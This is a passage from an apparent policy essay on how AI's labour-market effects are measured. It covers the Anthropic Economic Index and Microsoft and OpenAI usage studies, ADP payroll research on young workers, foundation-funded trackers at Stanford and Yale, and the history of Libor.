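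By August 2025 the service had lost more than 550 employees, over a tenth of its staff, through dismissals and early retirement under the Trump administration. It maintained that it was still carrying out its core mission, and that month it received permission to hire up to 450 people. That claim is plausible for warnings, since managers can move forecasters to an office where a storm is forecast, but it is less convincing for weather balloons. A few missed launches may barely change the average forecast, because forecasting models combine many kinds of readings, but they leave a permanent gap in the archive.

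### AI forecasts and the public archive

The archive has become more valuable because AI models learn from it, whereas conventional models calculate the weather from physical equations. AI models are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting center makes by running one modern model over decades of old observations. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5, comes from ECMWF and is free.

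In simplified terms, the model is trained to take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict it six hours later. A program compares the prediction with the archive, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats this over decades of weather. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model makes forty predictions in a row, each starting from the one before. The first starts from today's weather data, which usually comes from a public center that has combined the latest readings from stations, balloons and satellites.

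In *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) credit decades of public effort with making AI weather models possible. They work for the World Meteorological Organization and its member services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the models do depend on that public work. Private companies supplied much of the new technique. *Forecasting the Future* calls for companies to contribute models to the organization's shared forecasting system too, provided that users can trace how the models work and national services keep the authority to issue warnings.

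Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how much a company can add. It learned from reanalysis and from records of nearly 5,000 past storms. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Even checking those forecasts depends on public work, because government forecasters and aircraft establish where each storm went.

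### The same division for AI measurement

Under a similar arrangement for AI, a statistics office would survey a representative sample of firms and workers, set the definitions, and publish the results for free. Companies would then use those results to build and sell more detailed products, such as a forecast of AI adoption among dentists in Ohio. The office would have no reason to compete with these companies for customers, so it would have no reason to degrade the data it gave to others.

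Santorum's rule against public services that a company "could" provide would be a bad way to divide public from private measurement of AI. Ramp already publishes an index of AI adoption by businesses, so the rule might have ended the Census Bureau's survey, even though Ramp's index covers only its own customers. A better test is whether anyone else would cover the same population with the same method for decades.

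The weather model fits AI less well because firms' survey replies are confidential. A weather service can release every thermometer reading because none reveals anything private, but an office that surveys firms can publish only totals or let approved researchers use the records under supervision. Outsiders would therefore have less data to build on and fewer ways to find mistakes.

The second difficulty is that AI companies own the records of what people ask their systems to do, whereas nobody owns the atmosphere. A public agency would have to request or buy those records. The nearest precedent is NOAA's contracts for satellite data, and similar terms could include more than one supplier, a stated standard of quality, and a licence that allows publication. But a satellite company gains nothing by reporting the air as warmer than it is, and weather balloons would expose the error. An AI company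 could have reason to misreport records that show its product displaces workers or helps people do harm, and a government could check them only against its own, much coarser surveys.

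## Figures that AI companies and data firms publish about AI use

AI companies already publish summaries of records that a government would have to request or buy. The best-known is the Anthropic Economic Index, which describes what people ask Anthropic's AI system, Claude, to do. Other firms hold records relevant to AI's effects as a byproduct of their business. A payroll processor, for example, can see whom its clients hire.

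### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic made the first Index. The main analysis used a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, all from people with free or individual paid accounts, and left out business customers.

A program called Clio then had Claude match each conversation to the job task it most resembled. The tasks come from O\*NET, a Labor Department database with nearly 20,000 statements of what people in each occupation do. That list is too long for a single question, so Clio arranged it as a tree, and Claude chose a broad branch, then narrower ones until it reached a single task. To protect users, the analysts worked with totals and dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. They added up the tasks by occupation and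 put the totals online.

Computing occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of the conversations, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3 percent. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, and for at least three quarters in only 4 percent. Handa and colleagues classified 57 percent of the conversations as augmentation, in which a person learns something or works back and forth with Claude, and 43 percent as automation, in which Claude does the task with little help.

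These results are easy to misread. A question about diet counts toward the work of dietitians even if the person asking just wants to lose weight. The 36 percent therefore measures how far requests overlap with job descriptions, and few workers in some of those occupations may use AI. Active listening was the second most common skill in the conversations, probably because Claude tends to rephrase what users write and ask clarifying questions.

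The publisher also chooses where to draw the line between automation and augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, for example, Anthropic (2026) counts it as automation when someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Another analyst might call this collaboration, which would change the split even though people were using Claude in the same way.

### Microsoft's and OpenAI's studies

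Microsoft applied a similar procedure to 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, its free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, had a language model label each conversation with whichever of 332 work activities applied. They labeled the user's goal separately from what the AI did, so if someone asked how to fix a leaking tap, the user's activity would be repair and the chatbot's would be teaching. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of labels did not overlap.

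They then scored each occupation:

AI applicability = sum over the occupation's activities of (importance of the activity × share of its conversations in which the AI completed the task × share in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity)

The score counts only activities that make up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. Suppose a job is half writing and half lifting boxes. If Copilot completes 80 percent of writing requests and can handle a moderate part of the activity in 50 percent of them, the job scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and lifting boxes adds nothing. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. The score can rank occupations, but a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that AI can do a fifth of the job.

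The labels are the weakest part, and Microsoft tested them. People labeled 195 conversations by hand, and the model agreed with them on well over 90 percent of decisions. That sounds better than it is, because most of the 332 labels obviously don't apply to any given conversation. Statisticians use a measure called kappa to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

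If two readers each apply 50 of 1,000 possible labels and have 22 in common, they agree on 944, counting the labels that neither applied, but they would agree on about 905 by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.944 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.41. Microsoft's model scored 0.40 against the human readers, who scored only 0.51 against each other. The boundaries between activities are blurred, so even careful people would have chosen noticeably different labels.

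OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. Goldschlag reverses the finding by giving these as the figures for messages about work. At work, people used ChatGPT most often for writing.

Claude's users were asking mostly about software and writing, Copilot's users wanted to learn or communicate, and ChatGPT's users were mostly asking about their private lives. Much of the difference must come from who uses each product. Some may come from the dates and the labels, but finding out how much would require running one method on all three companies' conversations, which no outsider can do. Microsoft and Anthropic published their totals and the prompts they gave their models, but Microsoft withheld the conversations, citing legal and privacy obligations, and Anthropic released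 only aggregates. Privacy is a good reason, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell a census taker. But without the conversations, outsiders can check the method only on other data and can't check the published numbers.

### An index that keeps changing

The Economic Index has changed with almost every edition. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced "primitives", Claude's answers to set questions about each transcript, including how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. It also began counting the use of Claude through business software. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covered a single week in February.

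The question about success is the most doubtful of these because Claude judges its own results. Success is also hard to judge from a transcript. When researchers tested Microsoft's classifier of completed tasks on a public collection of chats, its agreement with human readers (kappa) was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another. The human readers' agreement with each other was only 0.25.

For the June edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with a slice of every day's conversations and began to label what Claude produced, such as a report, a recipe or a piece of code. Daily sampling shows patterns that no government survey could. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. This is also some evidence that the classifier works, since the deadline is set independently of the data.

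Anthropic had a good reason to change the method. A year earlier most use was conversation, and by 2026 much of it was long tasks that Claude carried out largely on its own. But readers who compare editions can't easily tell how much of a difference comes from the new method and how much from changes in how people use Claude. The Census Bureau had the same problem when it reworded its AI question, though it has changed the main question far less often.

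The June edition also included a survey that Anthropic launched in April and linked to respondents' use of Claude. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, leaving about 9,700 people. Ten percent thought they would probably lose their job within a year, and 38 percent of those who gave a reason cited AI. People who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

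No public survey can connect opinions with behavior in this way. But the respondents are not typical workers. About 30 percent had computing jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Heavy users may also be optimistic only because enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic found that the pattern held among people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, but acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter.

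### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic decides what the Index covers, when it appears and which results go into it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sarah Heck, who now leads the company's public policy team, were among the first paper's co-authors, whereas a government statistics office would not list its minister as an author.

In 2026 the company brought this work into the Anthropic Institute, which combines its economists with the team that studies how people use AI and the team that tests its models' most extreme abilities. Anthropic says the Institute aims to "tell the world what we're learning" about the challenges that powerful AI will bring, and promises candid reporting. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute under the new title of Head of Public Benefit. In 2021, Clark and Whittlestone had warned that AI companies might end up assessing their own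 work if governments did not act.

The announcement does not specify whom Clark reports to or give the Institute a right to publish without the company's consent. In May, Anthropic (2026) added that the Institute's work would increasingly provide "important inputs" to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The Trust also helped develop the research agenda. Its involvement could give the Institute's findings some weight inside Anthropic, but it would not stop an executive from withholding one. However honest its staff are, the Institute lacks the independence that matters for statistics, because the company that its results affect also controls it.

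Anthropic has published uncomfortable findings. For *Working with AI* (2026), its researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. It is hard to tell whether such a result hurts Anthropic. Evidence that AI spares jobs may reassure regulators, while evidence that it reduces hiring may attract customers who want to save on wages. Since either could help the company, readers can't judge its honesty from which result it publishes.

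A fixed release schedule like the Census Bureau's would be better evidence. In May, Anthropic promised to publish more detailed Index data more often. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard for the Index still listed June 26 as its last update. There may be an innocent explanation, but the Census Bureau scheduled about ten releases over those twenty weeks.

Goldschlag recommends that AI companies share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, which could match it to official employment records under existing confidentiality rules. Matching would let the agencies compare firms that buy AI with firms that don't, which an AI company can't do from its own records. Some companies have made agreements with the Labor Department.

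### Payments, payrolls and job advertisements

Data firms can see effects that AI companies can't, such as a job that nobody filled. Researchers have mainly used four of them.

| Firm | Main business | Record it holds | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Managing expenses | Payments for AI products | Free AI tools, and firms that are not customers |
| ADP | Processing payrolls | Pay, age and job titles | Government workers and many small firms |
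| Lightcast | Labor market data | Job advertisements | Jobs that firms fill without advertising |
| Revelio | Workforce data | Career profiles | People who have no profile or don't update it |

Ramp's records can show what firms stop buying as well as what they buy. A study that Goldschlag summarizes found that businesses that relied more on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr cut their spending there as their spending on AI rose. This is closer to direct evidence that AI is replacing freelancers than any adoption figure, but it covers only a small part of the labor market.

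AI makes job advertisements easier to write, so employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling. Payroll records avoid this problem because they show whom a firm paid. Clients of the payroll company ADP employ over 26 million American workers, and its files are large enough to track 23-year-old programmers separately from 45-year-old ones. The government's monthly household survey is too small to do this reliably.

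### Young workers in the payroll records

Three Stanford University economists used these files for the most discussed study of AI and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment by age. In November 2025, they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to other young workers.

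The August 2026 revision, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Exposed employment therefore stood this far below where it would have been had it grown like the rest:

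1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19 percent

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because of layoffs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the gap has widened to 19 percent. This is the raw gap, which was 15 percent in the data to July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. It isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 16 percent, which comes from a regression that adjusts for events affecting a whole firm, such as a bad year for its industry. The economists prefer the raw gap because it requires no modeling choices and because their adjusted results were more sensitive to improvements in how they process the data. However, the raw gap also includes the effects of events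 at particular firms that are unrelated to AI.

Critics responded to the first version immediately (Fortune, 2026). Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, used Lightcast's job advertisements, and Morgan Frank and colleagues used Revelio's profiles together with unemployment claims. Both groups found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT could not have started it. Google sells AI and has reason to welcome that finding, but Frank and colleagues reached it from different data.

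The ADP records support the critics on the timing. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it began to fall back after mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came afterward and took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level, where the decline should have stopped if it were only a return to normal.

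Other long-running causes could also explain the gap in employment. Adjusting for rising interest rates barely changes the estimate. The most exposed occupations lost about 18 percent of their young workers relative to the least exposed, but the figure drops to 9 percent once the economists adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The 18 percent estimate is better if graduates are losing out because AI does the kind of work that colleges teach. Otherwise, for example if the cause is disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 percent is better. Payroll records aren't enough to tell which is right. A study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, which used Lightcast and Revelio data, found that remote work predicts the fall in early-career hiring better than AI does. The gap in the ADP data remains after adjusting for remote work, perhaps because the two studies use different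 data.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm and have more workers in exposed occupations. The Stanford team compared its results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP records and 2.2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources nearly agree in finance, information and professional services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but differ in education, health and public administration. A change in how the bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figure to the whole economy. It is reasonable to conclude that large employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed office jobs, and that AI is one plausible cause among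 several.

The economists found the sharpest declines in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They identified those occupations with the Anthropic Economic Index, so a university study depends on how an AI company distinguishes automation from collaboration. The result held when they used later editions of the Index.

ADP gave the economists the data, supports their laboratory as a corporate member, and pays for a separate research project. It may review the paper, but only to prevent the disclosure of confidential information, and nothing suggests that it has shaped the findings. The larger limitation is that other researchers can't see the payrolls, though they can download occupation-level results, which Stanford updates monthly, and ask for the code. ADP also removes the identities of firms, so even the Stanford team can't check whether the employers that stopped hiring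 young people are the ones that bought AI.

### How the Federal Reserve lost its payroll data

ADP has also shown how quickly a company can withdraw its data. According to Warren (2025), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to ADP's chief executive, the company had sent the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, weekly records since at least 2018. The records covered about a fifth of private-sector employees and arrived with a one-week delay. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller cited the data in the footnotes of a speech on August 28, 2025. The data showed the job market weakening in late July, consistent with the official figures over which President Trump had dismissed McEntarfer four weeks before the speech.

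ADP stopped sending the data soon afterward. *The American Prospect* reported this first, and Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) confirmed it. The reason remains unknown, because ADP did not respond to Axios and the Federal Reserve declined to comment. Axios suspected that someone at ADP worried about upsetting payroll clients, who may not want their data to appear in a central banker's speech. The government shutdown that October also halted the official jobs reports, so the Federal Reserve had to prepare for its next interest rate decision with neither source, as Fortune (2025) reported.

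On October 28, the day after Warren's letter, ADP began publishing a weekly estimate, as Financial Planning's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed* notes. It gives the public the average weekly change in private employment over four weeks. The records that the Federal Reserve had lost were more detailed, and no public report since has indicated that ADP restored them.

ADP still argues that such data is valuable. ADP Research's *Private canaries* describes a paper which found that private records on jobs, incomes and spending could help predict the official jobs figures, and might have justified an earlier cut in interest rates in the summer of 2025. ADP has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible given what Waller saw in the records that August.

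Private payroll data also depend on the public figures they precede. ADP's clients are not a representative sample of employers, so once a year its economists adjust their series to represent the whole private sector (Richardson and Decker, 2026, *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report*). For 2026 they matched it to the March 2025 results of the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (ADP, 2026), which BLS compiles from state unemployment insurance records. Without that census, ADP could still count its clients' workers every week, but it would have much less basis for turning the count into a national figure.

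## Measurement paid for by foundations and run by universities

The most detailed public data from ADP's records come from a Stanford University laboratory funded partly by foundations and donors. Many American economic statistics began with private money of this kind. *On the Controversies behind the Origins of the Federal Economic Statistics* (Rockoff, 2019) found that individuals, private organizations and state governments developed most of the early series. By the end of the Second World War, the federal government had taken over the main ones.

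### How national income became an official figure

National income is roughly what everyone in a country earns in a year. Before the First World War, Americans argued bitterly about who received it. In 1920 Malcolm Rorty, who worked for the telephone company AT&T, and the socialist economist Nachum Stone led the founding of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit. According to NBER's *History*, they held very different views on policy but agreed that there was little data to argue from.

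The Commonwealth Fund gave the new National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) $35,000 in 1920, and the Carnegie Corporation added $95,000 over the next two years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Economic Research*. The founders put economists, businessmen and labor experts on the same board. They also barred the bureau from recommending policies, a rule that it still follows and that gives donors little opportunity to buy support for their views on taxes or wages.

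The Federal Trade Commission had also estimated national income, but Congress refused to fund more of its research. Then in 1932, three years into the Depression, the Senate told the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1932. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the NBER, and he and a small team delivered their figures on January 4, 1934. Income had fallen by 30 percent after adjusting for prices, according to College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP came to be part 2*. Trade associations and large businesses also contributed, according to *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department office that now produces the national accounts. The department published national income regularly from 1935 and gross national product, a broader measure of output, from 1942.

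The government got a working method and a year of work from Kuznets, who understood it best. But he lost control of how national income was defined. Kane's *Measures and Motivations* traces Kuznets's debate with Milton Gilbert, who produced the department's first estimates of gross national product. Kuznets wanted the figure to reflect what people gained from the economy, and doubted that all government spending belonged in it. Gilbert counted government purchases, including weapons, which suited officials who needed to know how much the economy could produce for a war. Both definitions answer reasonable questions, but after the takeover officials decided which question to answer.

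### The COVID Tracking Project

In March 2020 the federal government published no reliable national count of COVID-19 tests and hospital patients. Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, journalists at *The Atlantic*, started the COVID Tracking Project with Jeff Hammerbacher, who had been collecting figures separately. Erin Kissane became a co-founder soon afterward. Every day for a year, volunteers copied numbers from the websites of 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. They did much of this by hand because figures from dozens of health departments were hard to combine with software, according to UCSF Archives & Special Collections' *COVID Tracking Project records*.

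More than 800 volunteers and staff worked on the COVID Tracking Project, according to UCSF Library's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*. *The Atlantic* provided administrative help, but the project was otherwise independent and relied on foundation funding. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for example, gave $150,000 in 2020, according to Pandemic Pact's *Funding the Atlantic Monthly Group's COVID Tracking Project*.

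The COVID Tracking Project's founders had expected to run it for a few weeks, but some volunteers had worked more than 300 shifts by the end, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why COVID Tracking Project will stop reporting data March 7*. Meanwhile, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had set up its own team. More than a dozen people there collected figures from state websites overnight and confirmed them with the states in the morning, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void*. The government was by then also releasing hospital data, which Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* gives as one of the founders' reasons for stopping.

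The COVID Tracking Project's organizers ended it mainly on principle. *Properly the work of federal public health agencies* (2026), a post by a leader of a similar Canadian project, quotes the closing statement in which they argued that federal teams had far fuller data and could compel states to follow at least some standards. Madrigal told a radio station that the group had hoped all along to hand the work back to federal authorities, according to Audacy's *Why has The COVID Tracking Project stopped data collection?* They published the last daily update on March 7, 2021.

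When the COVID Tracking Project closed, it handed over a responsibility more than a working system, since the CDC already had its own. The closure also ended the project's weekly figures on race and nursing homes, along with an outside check on the official count. The University of California, San Francisco kept the data, screenshots of the state websites, notes on how each state defined its numbers, and the volunteers' internal discussions. Researchers can still use these to work out what a given number meant, which is rare for a project that has closed. The Sloan Foundation paid $249,866 for the archiving, according to Miller's *Grant Awarded to Archive COVID Tracking Project at The Atlantic*.

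The founders were right about the power to compel, but that power helps only while the authorities use it. States and counties began cutting back their public reporting in 2021. Johns Hopkins University gave these cuts as one reason for closing its global tracker in March 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world's leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023). If the volunteers had carried on, they could at most have recorded which numbers disappeared, because they copied what the states published.

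### Stanford's indicators and its AI Index

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its AI Economic Indicators on June 10, 2026, with three dashboards (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The first is a monthly update of the study of young workers in ADP's payroll records. The second tracks 12 signs that AI might be causing explosive economic growth, and so far shows no decisive evidence of it. The third compares surveys of AI use at work. One recent survey found that use fell, while two others found that it kept rising toward half of workers.

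The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists the project's funders as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and a large funder of work on AI risk), Schmidt Sciences, the Siegel Family Endowment and individual donors. The lab doesn't give the size or length of their grants. It decides what to publish, but ADP is more involved than an ordinary data supplier. The company's chief economist, Nela Richardson, appears on the project's team page and helped present the results at a public briefing in July. She knows the records better than any outsider could, but ADP's clients are the employers whose hiring the charts track, so it would be better if she only explained the data and left the conclusions to others.

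The project's named funders include no AI companies, but Google, its AI subsidiary DeepMind and Microsoft all support the wider laboratory, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Support* page shows. None of those three is among the lab's corporate affiliates, a group that includes ADP. An affiliate pays $50,000 a year and may ask that any extra money go to a particular topic, but the program's director decides how to spend it, and the lab must share the results with the public, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Corporate Affiliate Program*. These terms make it hard to suppress a finding, but they do less to stop a lab from neglecting topics that no sponsor asks about. Separate contracts govern the research that companies commission directly.

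The lab has also departed from the NBER's old rule. It coordinated a public statement by nearly 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, on the economic risks and opportunities of AI, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Economists are entitled to warn people, but a reader who thinks the warning is overblown may now distrust the charts, even though the one on explosive growth offers little support for alarm.

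Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report that began in 2017, has a wider scope and collects less data of its own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for instance, has a policy chapter that counts national AI strategies and the record number of AI bills that US state legislatures passed. A steering committee from universities and industry oversees the report. Google and OpenAI supported several earlier editions, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-directed the Index for some years. Because the Index mostly gathers figures that others have published, readers can check a number at its source. Industry could still influence which figures the report includes. A report that gives many pages to test scores and few to layoffs can leave a false impression even if every figure is correct.

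### The Yale Budget Lab's tracker

Three former Biden administration officials founded the Budget Lab at Yale in April 2024 to analyze federal policy. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, used the government's monthly household survey to ask whether the mix of occupations had changed unusually since ChatGPT appeared, and the lab updates the results as new survey data arrive. A standard way to measure such a change is:

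change in mix = ½ × sum over all occupations of |share of workers now − share in November 2022|

If clerks fall from 30 to 27 percent of workers and nurses rise from 10 to 13 percent while the other shares stay the same, the change is 3 points, meaning three in every hundred workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The researchers found a broadly stable labor market over the first 33 months, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, and an update reported in June 2026 still found only a modest effect.

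This can be true even though young workers' jobs fell at ADP's clients. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7 percent of employment in the ADP sample at the start. Even if half of them worked in the most exposed occupations, an 11 percent fall in that half would remove only 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.11, or about 0.4 percent, of all jobs, which would hardly show in a measure of the whole workforce.

The Budget Lab's politics have drawn more attention than its method. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called it "not nonpartisan", and Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Partisan by Design* (2026), a hostile account, reports that nine of its 18 listed staff worked for the Obama or Biden administrations. It also lists the lab's disclosed funders, among them Arnold Ventures, the Ford Foundation and Heising-Simons, and regards them as liberal. The staff's backgrounds are relevant, but the finding that AI has barely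 changed the job market does little political harm to an administration that promotes AI. The household survey is public, and according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*, the lab also publishes its methods and code, so its critics could redo the work.

The tracker sorts occupations using OpenAI's scores of AI exposure and Anthropic's usage data. Like Stanford's payroll charts, it therefore depends partly on how Anthropic labels conversations, though neither university takes its employment figures from an AI company.

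### An institute to improve official statistics

The NBER now hosts the Economic Measurement Research Institute, which develops methods for the official statistical agencies. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, awarded it $7 million over three years, and the Sloan Foundation also supports it, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Researcher to Help Lead Effort to Overhaul How Nation Measures Economy*, so most of its money is public even though a private nonprofit runs it. Its directors are Matthew Shapiro of the University of Michigan and Katharine Abraham of the University of Maryland, who was BLS commissioner when the Boskin Commission criticized the consumer price index.

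One of its teams wants to replace surveys of shops with retailers' existing records of each item sold. Ron Jarmin, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, works on that project and helps the institute deal with companies that hold data. Two other projects concern AI. One links official surveys, government records and business data to produce indicators of AI and jobs, and the other combines business data to measure which firms adopt AI and what happens to them, according to the NBER. Goldschlag wanted AI companies and statistical agencies to match data in this way.

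| Project | Main funders | Main data | Length of funding | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Economic Indicators | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Siegel, individuals | ADP payrolls, surveys, official statistics | Not stated by the lab | The lab; ADP may check for confidential information |
| Stanford AI Index | Stanford, with company support for earlier editions | Mostly figures that others have published | Yearly report | Stanford, with a steering committee |
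| Yale tracker | Foundations that support the Budget Lab | Government household survey, OpenAI and Anthropic data | One Ford grant to the lab ran for two years | The Budget Lab |
| Economic Measurement Research Institute | National Science Foundation, Sloan | Government and business records | Three years | The researchers; agencies decide whether to adopt a method |

### What short grants can and cannot pay for

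Foundations can move faster than Congress, and they can tolerate failures. A statistics office that released a half-tested series and then withdrew it would damage trust in its other figures, while a university can label a series experimental and drop it. Some of the 12 growth indicators at Stanford, for example, may turn out to be useless, but finding that out would do little harm.

The drawback of foundation grants is that they are short. The Ford Foundation gave the Yale lab $300,000 for its budget estimates from April 2024 to March 2026. Northeastern University's *Labor Implications of AI at the Nexus of Business Processes* describes a Sloan project on AI and labor that has $1.6 million for two years. Such a grant can pay for a study but not for a long series of measurements, and the foundation's staff may soon move on to another subject. Grants can be renewed, but a researcher who needs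 a renewal every two years has a reason to look for new and striking results instead of repeating last year's questions.

A project that looks permanent can also depend on short grants. Stanford's page on AI use at work draws on a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. A Washington Center for Equitable Growth grant covers three more rounds between August 2025 and July 2027, according to the center's *Tracking Generative AI Adoption at Work*, and the Russell Sage Foundation added $40,000. If nobody renews that money, Stanford will lose one of the series it compares, even if its own funding is secure.

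Such gaps are worrying partly because AI companies could easily fill them. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose 14 projects in August 2026 to share $1 million and up to $1 million in credits. The recipients range from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, so OpenAI was not simply rewarding one political side. Anthropic's research awards have been $10,000 to $50,000, with results due within six months, which is enough time to analyze existing data but not to build a data series. In June, Anthropic pledged $200 million for a research fund on AI's economic effects (AI Brief, 2026), almost 29 times the federal award to the NBER's new institute. Even with no conditions attached, a fund that size could make AI companies the main funders of the economists who study them.

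### Foundations as incubators

The Sloan Foundation's answer to the problem of short grants is that foundations should start measurement and governments should continue it. It has helped the NBER plan and "incubate" its institute since 2024, and cites Kuznets's work on national income as the precedent. A 2025 grant of $703,301 pays for workshops where experts from government, universities and industry, along with other possible funders, discuss how to use private data in official figures.

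The national income estimates succeeded, but under favorable conditions. The Senate asked for the figure in 1932, so Kuznets did not need to persuade anyone to want it. The Commerce Department could continue his work partly because government censuses and tax records supplied much of the raw material. The Federal Trade Commission's estimates, which lacked support in Congress, stopped. The Billion Prices Project lost its free Argentine index, and no government had adopted the method.

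An agency that wanted to take over Stanford's payroll charts would need ADP's permission every month, and ADP has already stopped sharing data with the Federal Reserve. Yale's calculation would be much easier to adopt because it uses a survey the government already owns, but for the same reason it adds less new information. Adoption also takes staff, and BLS has lost at least a fifth of its people. It would have to test a new method and run it alongside the old one for a while. The institute's close work with agency staff should help with the testing, but its grant does not pay BLS to produce a new series for decades.

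California offers a more promising arrangement. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses in the state's unemployment insurance claims. The researchers, from a university group called the California Policy Lab, built the tracker with the state's Employment Development Department. The state already collects the claims to pay benefits, so it could continue the series if the university's funding ended. But the claims have a serious gap, because graduates whom no firm has ever hired usually cannot claim, and the payroll records suggest that AI's effect is to reduce hiring of young people.

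## Consortia in which the measured industry takes part: Libor, the Health Effects Institute and AI groups

California's researchers could track job losses because the state already held the claims. Only the AI companies hold records of how people use their systems. Another way to reach those records is through a consortium that the companies help fund and run. Banks once ran such a body to produce an interest rate called Libor, and regulators fined them more than $9 billion for rigging it. Carmakers help fund the Health Effects Institute, which has studied air pollution since 1980 and has confirmed findings unfavorable to its industry funders.

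### How a bank could move Libor

Libor, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, published it every working day for ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it, according to the regulator Martin Wheatley's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012). These contracts included mortgages, company loans and above all interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed payments for payments that follow Libor.

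Each morning, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable sum from other banks just before 11 a.m. The question was hypothetical, so a bank that had not borrowed Swiss francs for months still had to name a rate. The data company Thomson Reuters then dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Libor Scandal* explains.

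Suppose eight banks give honest answers of 2.00, 2.02, 2.04, 2.06, 2.08, 2.10, 2.12 and 2.30 percent. Without the top two and the bottom two, the rate is:

(2.04 + 2.06 + 2.08 + 2.10) ÷ 4 = 2.07 percent

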